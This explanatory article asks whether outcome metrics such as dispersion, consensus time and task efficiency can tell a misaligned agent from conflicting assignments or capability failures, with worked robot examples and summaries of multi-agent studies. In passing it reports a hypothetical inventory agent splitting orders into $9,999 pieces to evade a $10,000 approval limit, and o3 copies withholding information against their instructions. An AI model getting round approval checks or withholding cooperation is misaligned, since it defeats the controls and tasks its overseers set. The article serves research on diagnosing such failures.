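# Can coordination metrics tell a misaligned agent from conflicting objectives?

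## Two explanations for a failure to coordinate

A multi-agent system is a group of robots or programs that act in a shared environment, each choosing its own actions. The members may be small robots in a swarm, programs that learn by trial and error from a reward signal (multi-agent reinforcement learning), or language models that exchange messages while they work on one task. Coordination means fitting the members' separate choices together. When it fails, engineers usually look first at measures of what the group did, such as how far apart the robots ended up, how long they took to agree, or how much of the task they finished. Finding the cause is harder, because quite different faults can produce the same outcome.

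Gathering, a basic problem in swarm robotics, is a simple example. *Gathering Autonomous Mobile Robots Under the Adversarial Defected View Model* (2026) describes it informally as bringing all the robots to one location that none of them knows in advance. Suppose an operator sets five warehouse robots to gather. Ten minutes later, four are together in the middle of the floor, and the fifth is twelve metres away by the loading door and stays there.

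One explanation is that the fifth robot is not doing what its operator assigned it. Perhaps its training rewarded it for keeping its battery full, and the charger is by the door. The other explanation is that every robot is doing what somebody assigned it, but the assignments cannot all be met. The security team may have set the fifth robot to stay within two metres of the door, while the safety team set the other four to stay at least ten metres away from the door. Then there is nowhere on the floor that all five robots can meet.

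An agent's *assigned objective* is what its designer or user set it to achieve. Its *pursued objective* is what its behaviour promotes, whether or not its software represents that as a goal. *Individual misalignment* is a gap between the two in a single agent. *Objective incompatibility* is a conflict between different agents' assigned objectives, so that the agents interfere with each other even when they pursue those objectives faithfully.

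Individual misalignment is therefore a mismatch between an agent's assignment and its behaviour. To establish it for the robot by the door, an investigator needs that robot's instructions and evidence of how it acts, and can in principle ignore what the other four were supposed to do. Objective incompatibility is a conflict among the assignments themselves, so it can exist before any robot has moved. The operator could have found it by checking the instructions against the floor plan, which is needed because the same assignments may conflict in one environment and not in another. For example, two robots that must both be charged by noon are in conflict if there is only one charger, but not if there are two.

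Both faults can occur at once, and either can be present without causing a visible failure. If the charger had been in the middle of the floor, the fifth robot would have joined the others for the wrong reason, and the operator would have counted the result as a success.

Whether an agent is misaligned can depend on the exact wording of its assignment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with two language-model agents. One manages inventory so that products are always available; the other manages cash flow by minimising the money tied up in unsold stock. The inventory agent raises its orders, the cash-flow agent delays them, the inventory agent marks everything "critical", and the cash-flow agent starts to require the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000. The inventory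 agent then splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets while the company's profits suffer. The conflict was in the assignments from the start, although someone who read only the log of split orders would suspect a rogue agent. If the inventory agent was also instructed to respect approval limits, the order-splitting is individual misalignment on top of the conflict.

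### Failures of skill

A third possibility is a *capability failure*, in which the objectives are sound but an agent falls short in skill, sensing, planning or communication. For example, the robot by the door may have a broken wheel. A diagnosis that leaves out this possibility will wrongly attribute such failures to the agents' objectives.

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study machines that act for people. They distinguish problems of control, where a machine fails to act on its own user's objective, from problems of cooperation, where the machines fail to work well together. Either kind of problem can come from objectives or from a lack of capability. A self-driving car may take the motorway although its passenger prefers the scenic road, or it may take the wrong road because it cannot calculate the best one. Two cars may cause a jam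 because each is seeking an empty motorway and only one can have it, or because they cannot plan and communicate well enough. A capability failure can therefore lie in one agent or in the group, whose members may each be competent alone but unable to work well together.

In robotics, individual robots routinely fail, and the other robots often cannot detect it. *When Robots Crash* (2026) studies gathering in a setting where all but two of the robots may stop for good and working robots act at unpredictable times, so a crashed robot looks the same as a slow one. Wherever the starting positions allow it, the paper's algorithm gathers the working robots without waiting for any particular robot. Whoever has to repair the swarm still needs to know why a robot is missing. *Rendezvous on a Line by Location-Aware Robots* (2017) measures how much longer gathering takes when the faulty robots are not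 identified in advance. It divides the time an algorithm takes to bring the working robots together by the time the best procedure would take if the faulty ones were known from the start.

Group failures are easier to mistake for bad intent. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, an agent managing a power grid reports after an outage that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent writing public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and invites residents to resume normal use. The surge in demand causes a worse blackout. The announcement looks reckless, but it resulted from an ambiguous word.

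The best evidence that capability failure can be large on its own comes from *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which excluded incompatible assignments in advance. *CooperBench* gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. For every pool of features, the researchers first wrote a joint solution that passed all the tests, so the assignments were achievable together. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, still succeeded only about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that did both features. Khatua and colleagues trace the failures to vague or late messages, broken commitments and wrong expectations about the partner, and treat them all as gaps in coordination skill. That classification seems least certain for broken commitments, because an agent can break a promise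 by losing track of it or by pursuing something else.

### What writers mean by "misalignment"

The literature uses "misalignment" for several of these faults. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses it for a divergence between an agent's goals and those of the supervisor that delegated the work, which is close to individual misalignment as defined above. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses it for disagreement between agents, measured within a single problem area as the probability that two randomly chosen agents hold incompatible goals. If four of the five robots hold one goal and the fifth holds a conflicting one, four of the ten possible pairs conflict and the score is 0.4, whether the fifth robot departed from its assignment or received a different one.

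Reviews of language-model teams use "misalignment" even more broadly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports a failure category called "inter-agent misalignment" that covers lost information and conflicting assumptions, which are mostly plain miscoordination. Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, trace misalignment to an earlier point, the language that designers and observers use. In their example, an observer sees agents coordinate, calls it cooperation, and then credits the agents with shared moral aims, when they are only maximising a common score.

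*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) attributes part of the confusion to two research communities using "alignment" differently. In multi-agent research, the word has come to mean fitting individual objectives to collective ones, while in AI safety it means that a system acts on human intentions and values. A team of agents can be aligned in one sense but not the other, for instance if they all work smoothly towards something no user asked for. From here on, "misalignment" refers only to a gap between the objectives a single agent is assigned and those it pursues.

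### The game concepts

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the distinction precise. A *game* specifies the players, the actions available to each, and a *payoff* for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves an objective. For example, a robot might get 1 if it meets its partner and 0 if it does not. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes, such as "move towards the nearest robot in view".

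Sourbut and colleagues give an example with two self-driving cars. A car's payoff is 6 if it is alone on the motorway and 2 if it is alone on the beachfront road. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The first number in each cell is the first car's payoff.

| | Second car: motorway | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
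| **First car: motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others do. If the second car takes the motorway, the first gets 3 on the motorway and 2 on the beachfront. If the second car takes the beachfront, the first gets 6 on the motorway and 0 on the beachfront behind the other car. The motorway is the first car's best response either way, and the same is true for the second car.

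A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has exactly one, with both cars on the motorway. *Welfare* is the sum or average of the payoffs, here the average. It is 3 at the equilibrium and 4 if the cars take different roads. The objectives in this game are incompatible in the sense that the cars cannot both get 6. If the payoffs in the table are the assigned objectives, the jam can occur without either car being misaligned or incompetent.

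Sourbut and colleagues describe each situation with two payoff tables, one for the machines and one for the people they act for, and build formal measures by comparing them. Individual misalignment appears as a difference between a machine's payoffs and those of the person it acts for, while objective incompatibility appears within the people's table alone.

Games also differ in how far the players' interests overlap. In a *common-interest* game, all players rank the outcomes identically. For example, two robots must meet at either of two docks, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. This game has two equilibria of this simple kind, one at each dock, but the robots can still fail by heading for different docks. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, produced a similar failure with GPT-3.5, by now an old model. They trained one copy on the American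 convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The pair failed because it lacked a shared convention, not because anything was wrong with either copy's objective, so this was a capability failure of the group.

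In a *mixed-motive* game the agents' interests overlap only in part, as with the two cars. Over many trips both would gain from taking turns on the motorway, but on any single trip the car that gives way gets 2 instead of 3, while the other gets 6. Hammond and colleagues warn that some games only look like common interest. Two agents both told to "win the prize" have symmetric objectives, but if only one can win, their preferences over outcomes are opposed. Giving every robot the same instruction therefore does not ensure that their assignments are compatible.

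### What each cause calls for

Individual misalignment calls for repairing, retraining or removing an agent. This doesn't help when objectives are incompatible. If either car were replaced with another that served its passenger just as faithfully, the jam would return. Incompatible objectives call for changing the objectives or adding rules, payments or bargaining. A rule that the cars take turns on the motorway would raise each car's average from 3 to 4. Capability failure calls for better skills, clearer messages or agreed conventions. Hammond and colleagues expect failures among agents with the same goal to become rarer as AI systems grow more capable, whereas conflicts of interest may get worse, since a more capable agent is better at getting its own way. Waiting for a better model is therefore a reasonable response to capability failure, but a poor one to incompatible objectives.

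In practice, causes and remedies match less closely than this suggests. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of one language model in a setting where each held information that others needed. All ten were told to maximise the group's total revenue, and they lost nothing by sending information. Copies of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the achievable output. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request truthfully, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them and submit finished tasks, o3 reached 15%. The low output was mostly due to the copies withholding information, against their instructions.

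Paying o3 a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information it sent nearly tripled its output. Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared freely, did slightly worse with the payment. Both results are what a diagnosis based on withholding would predict. But GPT-5-mini also withheld information, by the same test, and it gained more from step-by-step instructions (99%) than from the payment (75%). Payment is also the standard remedy for conflicting objectives, yet it worked on o3 even though all ten copies had the same assigned objective, so an operator who inferred from its success that the assignments had been in conflict would have been wrong.

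## What dispersion, consensus time and task efficiency show

Dispersion, consensus time and task efficiency are all *outcome metrics*, meaning that an engineer calculates them from what a group did or achieved, without looking at what its members were assigned. They detect real faults, often early. But each depends on the engineer's measurement choices, some of which can make a failure look like a success.

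### Dispersion

*Dispersion* is how far apart the agents' positions, opinions or estimates are. The usual measure is the standard deviation. For N agents with values x₁ to x_N and an average of m, it is

dispersion = √( [(x₁ − m)² + … + (x_N − m)²] / N )

For robots on a floor, each difference is the distance from the group's centre.

If four of the five warehouse robots are at one spot and the fifth is twelve metres away by the door, the group's centre is 2.4 metres from the four and 9.6 metres from the fifth. The squared distances add up to 115.2 and average 23.04, so the dispersion, which is the square root of that average, is 4.8 metres. Five robots in a line, 3.4 metres apart, have the same dispersion and have also failed to gather, but no single robot has strayed from the rest.

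The median distance from the median position separates the two cases. It is zero for the group with the stray, since four of its five robots are at the median, and 3.4 metres for the line. An operator who looked only at this measure would miss the stray, so it makes sense to compute both measures. Plotting dispersion over time also helps. A steady fall means the group is still closing up, while levelling off well above zero suggests that something is keeping the members apart.

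Whether low dispersion is good depends on the task. In gathering, a value near zero means success, but in coverage, where robots have to spread out to watch or search an area, it means that they are all looking at the same spot.

Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, studied a task of the second kind. Language-model agents directed drones over a ten-by-ten grid where disasters broke out and changed in severity. In one arrangement, the agents talked, voted, and sent every drone to the winning zone. In the other, they talked and then each agent chose for itself. Wu and Ito measured deviation as the average distance between each agent's choice and the group's mean choice, and coverage as the share of disasters contained within two rounds of becoming severe.

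Coverage averaged 95% when agents chose for themselves and 68% when they voted. Part of this gap follows from the design, because a team that must send every drone to one zone cannot attend to two. Coverage was under 80% when the agents all did the same thing, highest at a mean deviation of about 2 to 3.5, and lower again when they rarely agreed. Choosing zones at random gave 75%, which was better than voting but much worse than discussion followed by individual choice, so coverage depended on more than the amount of spread.

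Coverage also varied with the agents' instructions. Teams whose members had distinct or even conflicting roles, such as putting casualties first or keeping travel costs down, reached about 97% coverage, against 92% for teams with identical prompts. Some conflict among the assigned objectives went with higher coverage, so an engineer who watched only coverage would have had no reason to look for the conflict. The evidence is thin, with five runs per setting on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 2 that are now well out of date, and Wu and Ito call the study exploratory.

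### Consensus time

*Consensus time* is the earliest round from which the gap between any two agents stays within a set tolerance ε. The definition requires lasting agreement because a group can agree temporarily between disputes.

The metric is easiest to interpret for *linear averaging*, in which every agent holds a number and in each round replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and the numbers it hears. Suppose that all the agents hear one another and that each moves a tenth of the way towards the group's average. Their moves cancel out, so the average stays where it is. Every agent keeps 0.9 of its distance from that average, and the spread of the group also shrinks to 0.9 of its previous size. Writing D(t) for the spread after t rounds and λ for the decay rate (here 0.9),

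D(t) = λᵗ × D(0)

Agreement comes when D(t) has fallen to ε. Taking logarithms gives

consensus time = ln(D(0)/ε) / ln(1/λ)

To go from a spread of 10 to a spread of 0.1, the group must reduce its disagreement a hundredfold. At a rate of 0.9, ln(100)/−ln(0.9) is 43.7, so the group needs 44 rounds. If the agents move halfway to the average each round, the rate is 0.5 and they need 7. The tolerance affects the number of rounds much less than the rate does. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.05 adds seven rounds at a rate of 0.9 and one at a rate of 0.5.

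When agents hear only their neighbours, the decay rate depends on the communication network. In a ring of N agents, where each gives equal weight to itself and its two neighbours, the rate is (1 + 2cos(2π/N))/3, which is about 0.873 for ten agents and 0.967 for twenty. Reducing the standard deviation a hundredfold takes at most 34 rounds with ten agents and 139 with twenty, so doubling the ring roughly quadruples the time. Consensus time is most useful as a test of the network, because an engineer who knows the layout can work out this limit in advance and check for broken links or a bottleneck if the group takes far longer.

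The calculation assumes that every agent moves toward the average. Suppose instead that five agents all hear one another, but only four move halfway to the group's average each round, while the fifth never moves. The four start at 10 and the fifth at 0, so the average is 8 and the four move to 9. The gap shrinks to 0.9 of its size every round, and agreement takes 44 rounds instead of 7. Five cooperative agents that start at the same numbers and each move a tenth of the way to the average would have the same gap in every round and the same consensus time. The groups differ only in where they settle, which is 8 for the cooperative group and 0 for the group with the stubborn agent. With two stubborn agents that hold different numbers, the group never agrees and its consensus time is infinite.

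Infinite values are a practical problem because every experiment has a time limit. If an engineer excludes runs that don't finish in time, a system that either agrees quickly or never agrees will look fast. The average time therefore needs to be reported with the share of unfinished runs.

### Stubborn minorities

A *zealot* is an agent that broadcasts a fixed opinion and never updates it. In *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022) put zealots into a swarm of 100 Kilobots, small mobile robots that exchange infrared messages over about ten centimetres. The robots had to settle on red or blue, which were equally good, and started evenly split. Half of the zealots broadcast red and the other half broadcast blue.

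The researchers compared two rules for the other robots. Under the *voter rule*, a robot that hears an opinion different from its own adopts it. Under *cross-inhibition*, which comes from a model of honeybees choosing a nest site, the robot instead becomes undecided, then adopts the next opinion it hears.

With the voter rule, four zealots among 96 cooperative robots kept the swarm undecided for most of the experiment. With 20 zealots, robots using the voter rule reached no agreement within an hour, whereas those using cross-inhibition quickly settled on one colour and kept to it. With 30 zealots and 70 cooperative robots, large majorities often formed under cross-inhibition but did not last, and the swarm wavered more than once during the hour.

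The difference comes from what happens when robots disagree. Suppose a swarm has ten zealots for each colour, and 60 of the flexible robots favour red while 20 favour blue. When a flexible red robot meets a flexible blue one, either is equally likely to be the speaker, so under the voter rule these meetings cancel out on average and only the zealots shift the balance. The blue zealots have 60 robots to convert and the red zealots have only 20, so the swarm drifts back towards an even split. Under cross-inhibition, a blue robot meets disagreement more often than a red one does, so it is more likely to lose its opinion. Once undecided, it will probably hear red next. The majority therefore grows unless there are enough zealots to stop it.

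In the equations of Reina and colleagues, a very large swarm reaches that point at 40% zealots. The robot swarm became unstable at 30% because chance fluctuations matter more in a small group. The result also depends heavily on how consensus is defined. With 20 zealots among 100 robots, the equations predict a steady state in which about 69 of the 80 flexible robots hold the winning colour. Adding the ten zealots on that side gives 79. The swarm would therefore quickly pass a test requiring 75% agreement but fail one requiring 80%.

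Persistent indecision can come from a few stubborn robots (zealots) or from *noise*, meaning that every robot occasionally changes its opinion at random. When the two options are equally good, zealots and noise have mathematically equivalent effects on the voter model at the level of the whole swarm. A swarm can also reach lasting agreement on the wrong option. When one option was slightly better than the other, cross-inhibition could lock a simulated swarm into the worse one. A version of the voter rule that gave better options more frequent votes usually returned the swarm to the better option, but with a smaller and less steady majority.

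In the robot swarm, opposed minorities showed up as indecision. They can also be almost undetectable, as in the model in *Effective Leadership and Decision-Making in Animal Groups on the Move* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2005). Its simulated animals turn away from neighbours that are too close, and otherwise move towards neighbours within range and line up with them. A few informed members also have a preferred direction, which they balance against staying with the group. No animal can tell which others are informed.

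Couzin and colleagues then gave two informed subgroups different preferred directions. If the subgroups were equal in size and the directions were close, the group travelled along the average of the two. Beyond a critical angle, it took one direction or the other at random. If one subgroup was larger, the group tended to go that subgroup's way. As long as the animals keep together, dispersion is low and they agree on a heading, even though some informed members are not travelling in their preferred direction. A single trip would therefore look well coordinated. Repeated trips from the same start would hint at the conflict, because the direction would vary.

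### Agreement on the wrong answer

Low dispersion can also hide a mistake that the whole group shares. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents searching a 50-by-50 grid for one target. Each agent kept a *belief*, the probability for each cell that the target was there, and walked towards the most likely cell. All four had the same objective, and none was set up to deceive the others.

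Farr and colleagues varied what the agents told each other. In some teams, agents exchanged nothing. In others, every agent sent its single best guess at each step. In a third group of teams, every agent sent its five most likely cells and their probabilities at each step. In the remaining teams, agents sent this same list only after their own uncertainty had changed noticeably. The researchers measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two beliefs are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. The results below are for searches in which at least three agents had to reach the target within 200 steps.

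| What agents sent | Disagreement at the end | Searches that succeeded | Searches that failed with the agents in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.409 | 13% | 0% |
| Best guess, every step | 0.003 | 35% | 65% |
| Five likeliest cells, every step | 0.005 | 66% | 34% |
| Five likeliest cells, only after a change | 0.043 | 71% | 2% |

The teams with the lowest disagreement succeeded about half as often as teams with fourteen times as much disagreement. When agents sent messages at every step, every team that failed did so while its agents agreed. Farr and colleagues call this *malignant epistemic herding* and explain it as a feedback loop. An agent that becomes confident about a wrong cell has more influence on its peers, who become more confident too and pass the same error back. The agents count each repetition as new evidence, although none of them has seen anything new. Sending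 messages only after a change breaks the loop, and it also reduced traffic from more than 1,500 messages per search to fewer than 30.

Farr and colleagues count a search as herding if it failed while disagreement was below 0.2. That definition could include a team that had found the target but ran out of time. There were probably few such cases, because in failed searches the agents' average belief in the true cell stayed close to its starting value of about one in 2,500.

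The study also shows that a time metric that leaves out failures can favor less successful teams. In the searches that needed only two agents at the target, teams that sent best guesses had the shortest average time to success, 82 steps, compared with 94 for teams that sent messages only after a change. These averages include only successful searches, and the teams that sent best guesses succeeded in 39% of their searches, compared with 73% for the other teams.

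This was a capability failure of the group, and neither low disagreement nor quick agreement revealed it. The experimenters could detect it because they knew where the target was. An operator of a real search team usually doesn't know that, and would have to check the shared belief against fresh observations that had not already passed through the group.

### Task efficiency

*Task efficiency* is what the group achieved divided by either the best achievable result or the resources used. In the jam between the two self-driving cars, the average payoff is 3 out of a possible 4, so the efficiency is 75%.

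That sounds respectable until one asks what the cars would get by tossing coins. The four combinations of roads have average payoffs of 3, 4, 4 and 0, so random choice gives 2.75, or 69% of the best. A score that corrects for chance is

(observed − random) / (best − random)

which for the jam is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. The cars are capturing only a fifth of what coordination could add to luck. Often nobody knows the best achievable result, and researchers need some other yardstick, such as the single coding agent with which Khatua and colleagues compared their pairs. With a sensible baseline, efficiency is good for measuring how much a failure costs and whether a repair has recovered the loss.

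*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire et al., 2026) shows how misleading metrics can be without a baseline. In the paper's game, several agents compete in each round for a single prize. An agent that arrives alone gets the whole prize. If some but not all arrive together, each gets a small share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. Taking turns gives the group the highest total reward and splits it equally. Efficiency is the total reward divided by the total value of the prizes on offer. Fairness is the fewest solo wins by any agent divided by the most, counting only agents that have won at least once.

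The last condition keeps one excluded agent from forcing the score to zero, but it also hides the exclusion. If one agent wins every round, the calculation includes only that agent, so the fewest and most wins are the same number and fairness is a perfect 1.

Papadopoulos and colleagues capture what these scores miss by sliding a window along the record of rounds. The window covers as many rounds as there are agents, and it gets full marks if each agent wins exactly once in it. For a window without ties, their main version divides the number of different winners by the number of wins and squares the result. With two agents, the score is 1 if both win and 0.25 if one wins twice. The three invented twelve-round records below show the effect, followed by the result Papadopoulos and colleagues measured for random play.

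| Winners | Efficiency | Fairness | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in turn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A six times, then B six times | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| A twelve times | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Two agents acting at random, 10,000 rounds | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

Efficiency and fairness scores are the same for turn-taking and monopoly, and nearly as high for random play. Agents were then trained by Q-learning, a basic method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. Trained pairs scored 0.32 on alternation, lower than random pairs. Trained groups of five scored 0.06, compared with 0.24 for random groups, although their fairness score based on total rewards was 0.96. The learners were simple, and the paper leaves open whether better methods would learn to take turns. A more elaborate learner, tried with three agents, did no better.

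The alternation score shows only that turn-taking has broken down. Each learner was pursuing its own reward, as assigned, and only one agent at a time can have the full prize. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the breakdown partly to that conflict, but also to the agents' inability to connect giving way now with winning later, the constant changes in one another's behaviour, and the lack of any signal for whose turn it is. The last three causes are capability failures.

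### Metrics for whole swarms

A swarm's efficiency on one task in one setting is weak evidence of how it will cope with more robots, bad weather or breakdowns. In *Improved Swarm Engineering*, Harwell and Gini (2020) propose metrics for how well a swarm handles such changes, all calculated from a performance curve P, such as the number of boxes delivered in each time step.

*Scalability* asks how much of the possible benefit the swarm gets from extra robots. Harwell and Gini adapt a formula that Karp and Flatt devised for supercomputers. If the number of robots rises by a factor p and performance by a factor s, the part of the work that does not benefit is

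e = (1/s − 1/p) / (1 − 1/p)

and scalability is 1 − e, added up over the time steps. If an operator doubles a swarm and deliveries double, e is 0 and scalability for that step is 1. If deliveries rise by 60%, e is 0.25 and scalability 0.75. If they do not rise at all, scalability is 0.

Two related metrics test for self-organisation. The first is whether the performance lost to robots getting in each other's way grows more slowly than the swarm, and the second is whether total performance grows faster than the swarm. If ten robots deliver 50 boxes an hour and twenty deliver 110, the surplus over proportional growth is 110 − 2 × 50, or ten boxes an hour.

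Harwell and Gini measure *flexibility*, how a swarm responds to changes in its environment, against two opposite ideals. A perfectly *reactive* swarm's performance rises and falls in exact proportion to the conditions, while a perfectly *adaptive* swarm's performance stays the same. Each score is the distance between the observed performance curve and the ideal one, calculated by *dynamic time warping*, which stretches one curve in time so that a late response does not count as a wrong one. As with dispersion, the engineer must decide which ideal suits the task.

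*Robustness* concerns problems inside the swarm. Harwell and Gini use the same kind of distance for noise from faulty sensors and motors, comparing performance with and without it. They also model robots that join, break down permanently, or leave for repair, and ask how well performance holds up as the swarm's size changes.

Operators can use these metrics to predict problems of scale before buying the robots. An earlier study, Harwell and Gini's *Swarm Engineering Through Quantitative Measurement of Swarm Robotic Principles*, simulated swarms that collected objects and carried them to a nest. It compared robots that wandered at random with two more sophisticated kinds that remembered where they had seen objects. The sophisticated robots collected more in small swarms, but the wanderers already had better scalability scores in swarms of up to 1,024 robots. At 16,384 robots, the wanderers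 collected the most, as Harwell and Gini had predicted.

Harwell and Gini define the metrics for a swarm of identical robots that all run the same control program, with a single measure of performance for the whole swarm. This is suitable for comparing control programs. The definitions don't account for a robot with a different objective, so its effect would appear as lower performance. Identifying that robot is a fault detection problem.

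### Metrics for groups with separate interests

Where each agent earns its own reward, a single total can hide a great deal. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-Pool Resource Appropriation*, simulated agents that gather apples from a shared orchard. Apples grow back faster where others are still standing nearby, so a patch that the agents strip bare does not recover. An agent can also fire a beam that puts another agent out of play for a while. The researchers tracked four numbers:

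- *Efficiency* is the total reward per time step.
- *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if four agents earn 10 each, and 0.25 if one earns 40 and the others nothing.
- *Sustainability* is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a steady harvest gives about 500, and an early scramble that empties the orchard gives a much lower figure.
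- *Peace* is the average number of agents in play. If ten agents take part and two are out at any moment on average, peace is 8.

The four metrics are most useful together. As the agents learned to gather, they began to strip the orchard, and efficiency and sustainability fell. Later both recovered while peace fell, because the agents had learned to knock one another out of play, so fewer were gathering at any moment. Someone looking only at efficiency could have concluded that the agents had learned restraint.

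Even so, peace counts the agents that are out of play without recording which agents put them there. Ten agents that each fire once and one agent that fires ten times can produce the same score. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs a log of every interaction, with the time, the agent that acted, what it did and which agent it affected. In 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded some of this information by keeping the winner of each round and the order of the wins. A full log would show whether one agent starts most of the conflicts or whether they arise wherever two agents want the same apples. The investigator would still need the agents' assignments to decide whether the agent that fires most is disobeying its instructions or following them.

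### The metrics side by side

| Metric | What it detects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | A group that is not closing up, or not spreading out | Whether one member or all of them are responsible; whether the shared position is right |
| Consensus time | Slow or broken communication; opposed minorities that block agreement | Whether slow agreement comes from cautious members or a stubborn one |
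| Task efficiency | The size of a loss, and whether a repair recovers it | How much of the score is luck; who gets the benefit |
| Fairness ratio | Unequal numbers of wins among agents that win at all | Complete exclusion; the order of the wins |
| Alternation | Monopoly or chance where there should be turn-taking | Whether agents are unable or unwilling to take turns |
| Scalability | Crowding and interference as a swarm grows | Effects of members that run a different program |
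| Flexibility | Poor response to changing conditions | Whether the swarm should react to the change or resist it |
| Robustness | Performance lost to noise or breakdowns | Which robot is at fault |
| Equality | Concentration of rewards | Whether the designers intended equal shares |
| Sustainability | Early exhaustion of a shared resource | Whether later recovery comes from restraint or exclusion |
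| Peace | Agents forcing one another out of play | Who attacked whom |
| Interaction log | Who acts against whom, and when | What each agent had been assigned to do |

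## Why the same readings fit both explanations

If a group with a misaligned agent and a group with conflicting assignments behave identically, every outcome metric has the same value for both. An example with three robots shows that this can happen.

### Three robots in a corridor

The robots drive along a corridor with a marker at 0 metres and a charger at 6 metres. The operator wants all three within one metre of each other. In each step, a robot moves to the midpoint between the group's mean position, which it receives by radio, and its own target:

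next position = (group's mean position + own target) / 2

Robots 1 and 2 head for 0 metres, and robot 3 heads for 6 metres. If they start at 1, 3 and 8 metres respectively, they move as follows.

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Mean | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 1.41 |
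| At rest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |

From the first step on, robot 3 stays three metres from the other two, half the distance between the targets. The three robots are never all within a metre of each other, so their consensus time is infinite.

At least three histories could explain this run. In the first, the operator assigned the marker to all three robots, but training left robot 3 pursuing the charger, which is individual misalignment. In the second, the operator assigned the charger to robot 3, and it obeys. The assignments then conflict, because robots at the marker and the charger cannot be within a metre of each other. In the third, the operator assigned the marker to all three robots, but robot 3's faulty camera places the marker six metres too far along. This is a capability failure, because robot 3 would go to the marker if its camera worked.

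| | Robot 3 is misaligned | Assignments conflict | Robot 3's camera is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion at rest | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Consensus time | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Task efficiency (share of robots gathered) | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average distance from assigned targets | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| The same distance if all three worked as assigned | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

The three outcome metrics have the same values under both explanations because they depend only on where the robots went, which is the same in both cases. Any other number calculated from those positions would also be the same, including the output of a machine-learning classifier.

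The average distance from assigned targets does differ, because it depends on the assignments. If the operator assigned the marker to every robot, they rest 1, 1 and 4 metres from their assigned targets, an average of 2. If the operator assigned robot 3 to the charger, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.33. Obedient, working robots would get the same result with these targets and this rule, so no robot has underperformed in that case. This average still cannot distinguish the misaligned robot from the one with the faulty camera.

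### What averaging hides, and what no recording contains

A group with one stray can have the same dispersion as an evenly spaced line, as with the five warehouse robots. Also tracking the mean throughout the run does not always distinguish the two. Suppose three other robots start from the same positions as the original group and follow the same rule, but their targets are about −1.46, 2 and 5.46. They come to rest in an evenly spaced line at 0.27, 2 and 3.73, yet their mean and dispersion match the original group's at every step.

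Keeping the individual positions solves that problem. The operator could then see that two of the original robots had met, while no two robots in the line had. If the operator also knows the movement rule, the recording reveals each robot's target. Rearranging the formula gives

own target = 2 × next position − group's mean position

Robot 3 moved to 5 when the mean was 4, so its target was 2 × 5 − 4, or 6. It moved to 4.5 when the mean was 3, which again gives 6. An operator who doesn't know the rule has to be more careful, because a robot that ignored the group and parked at 4 metres would leave all three robots in the same final positions. The early steps would show the difference, because that robot would have been at 4 from the first step on.

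Even this complete recording shows only what robot 3 pursued. Whether 6 was the right target depends on an instruction that the operator gave before the robots moved, which can't be recovered from their movements. The other two robots' agreement doesn't show that they were right, because the operator may have assigned the charger to all three. In that case, robot 3 is the only one that obeyed, and the two that met at 1 metre are at fault.

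In practice, different causes often produce different behaviour. A faulty camera may cause jittery movement, while a robot pursuing the wrong target drives smoothly. An investigator can then use a recording to judge which cause is more likely, but only if they already know how such faults usually look. But the two causes can also produce identical behaviour, as in the corridor example, so no outcome metric can be a general test for either.

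### When agents may report false objectives

One remedy is to ask the agents for their objectives, which works if they all answer truthfully. A theorem from distributed optimisation shows how badly this can fail if some do not.

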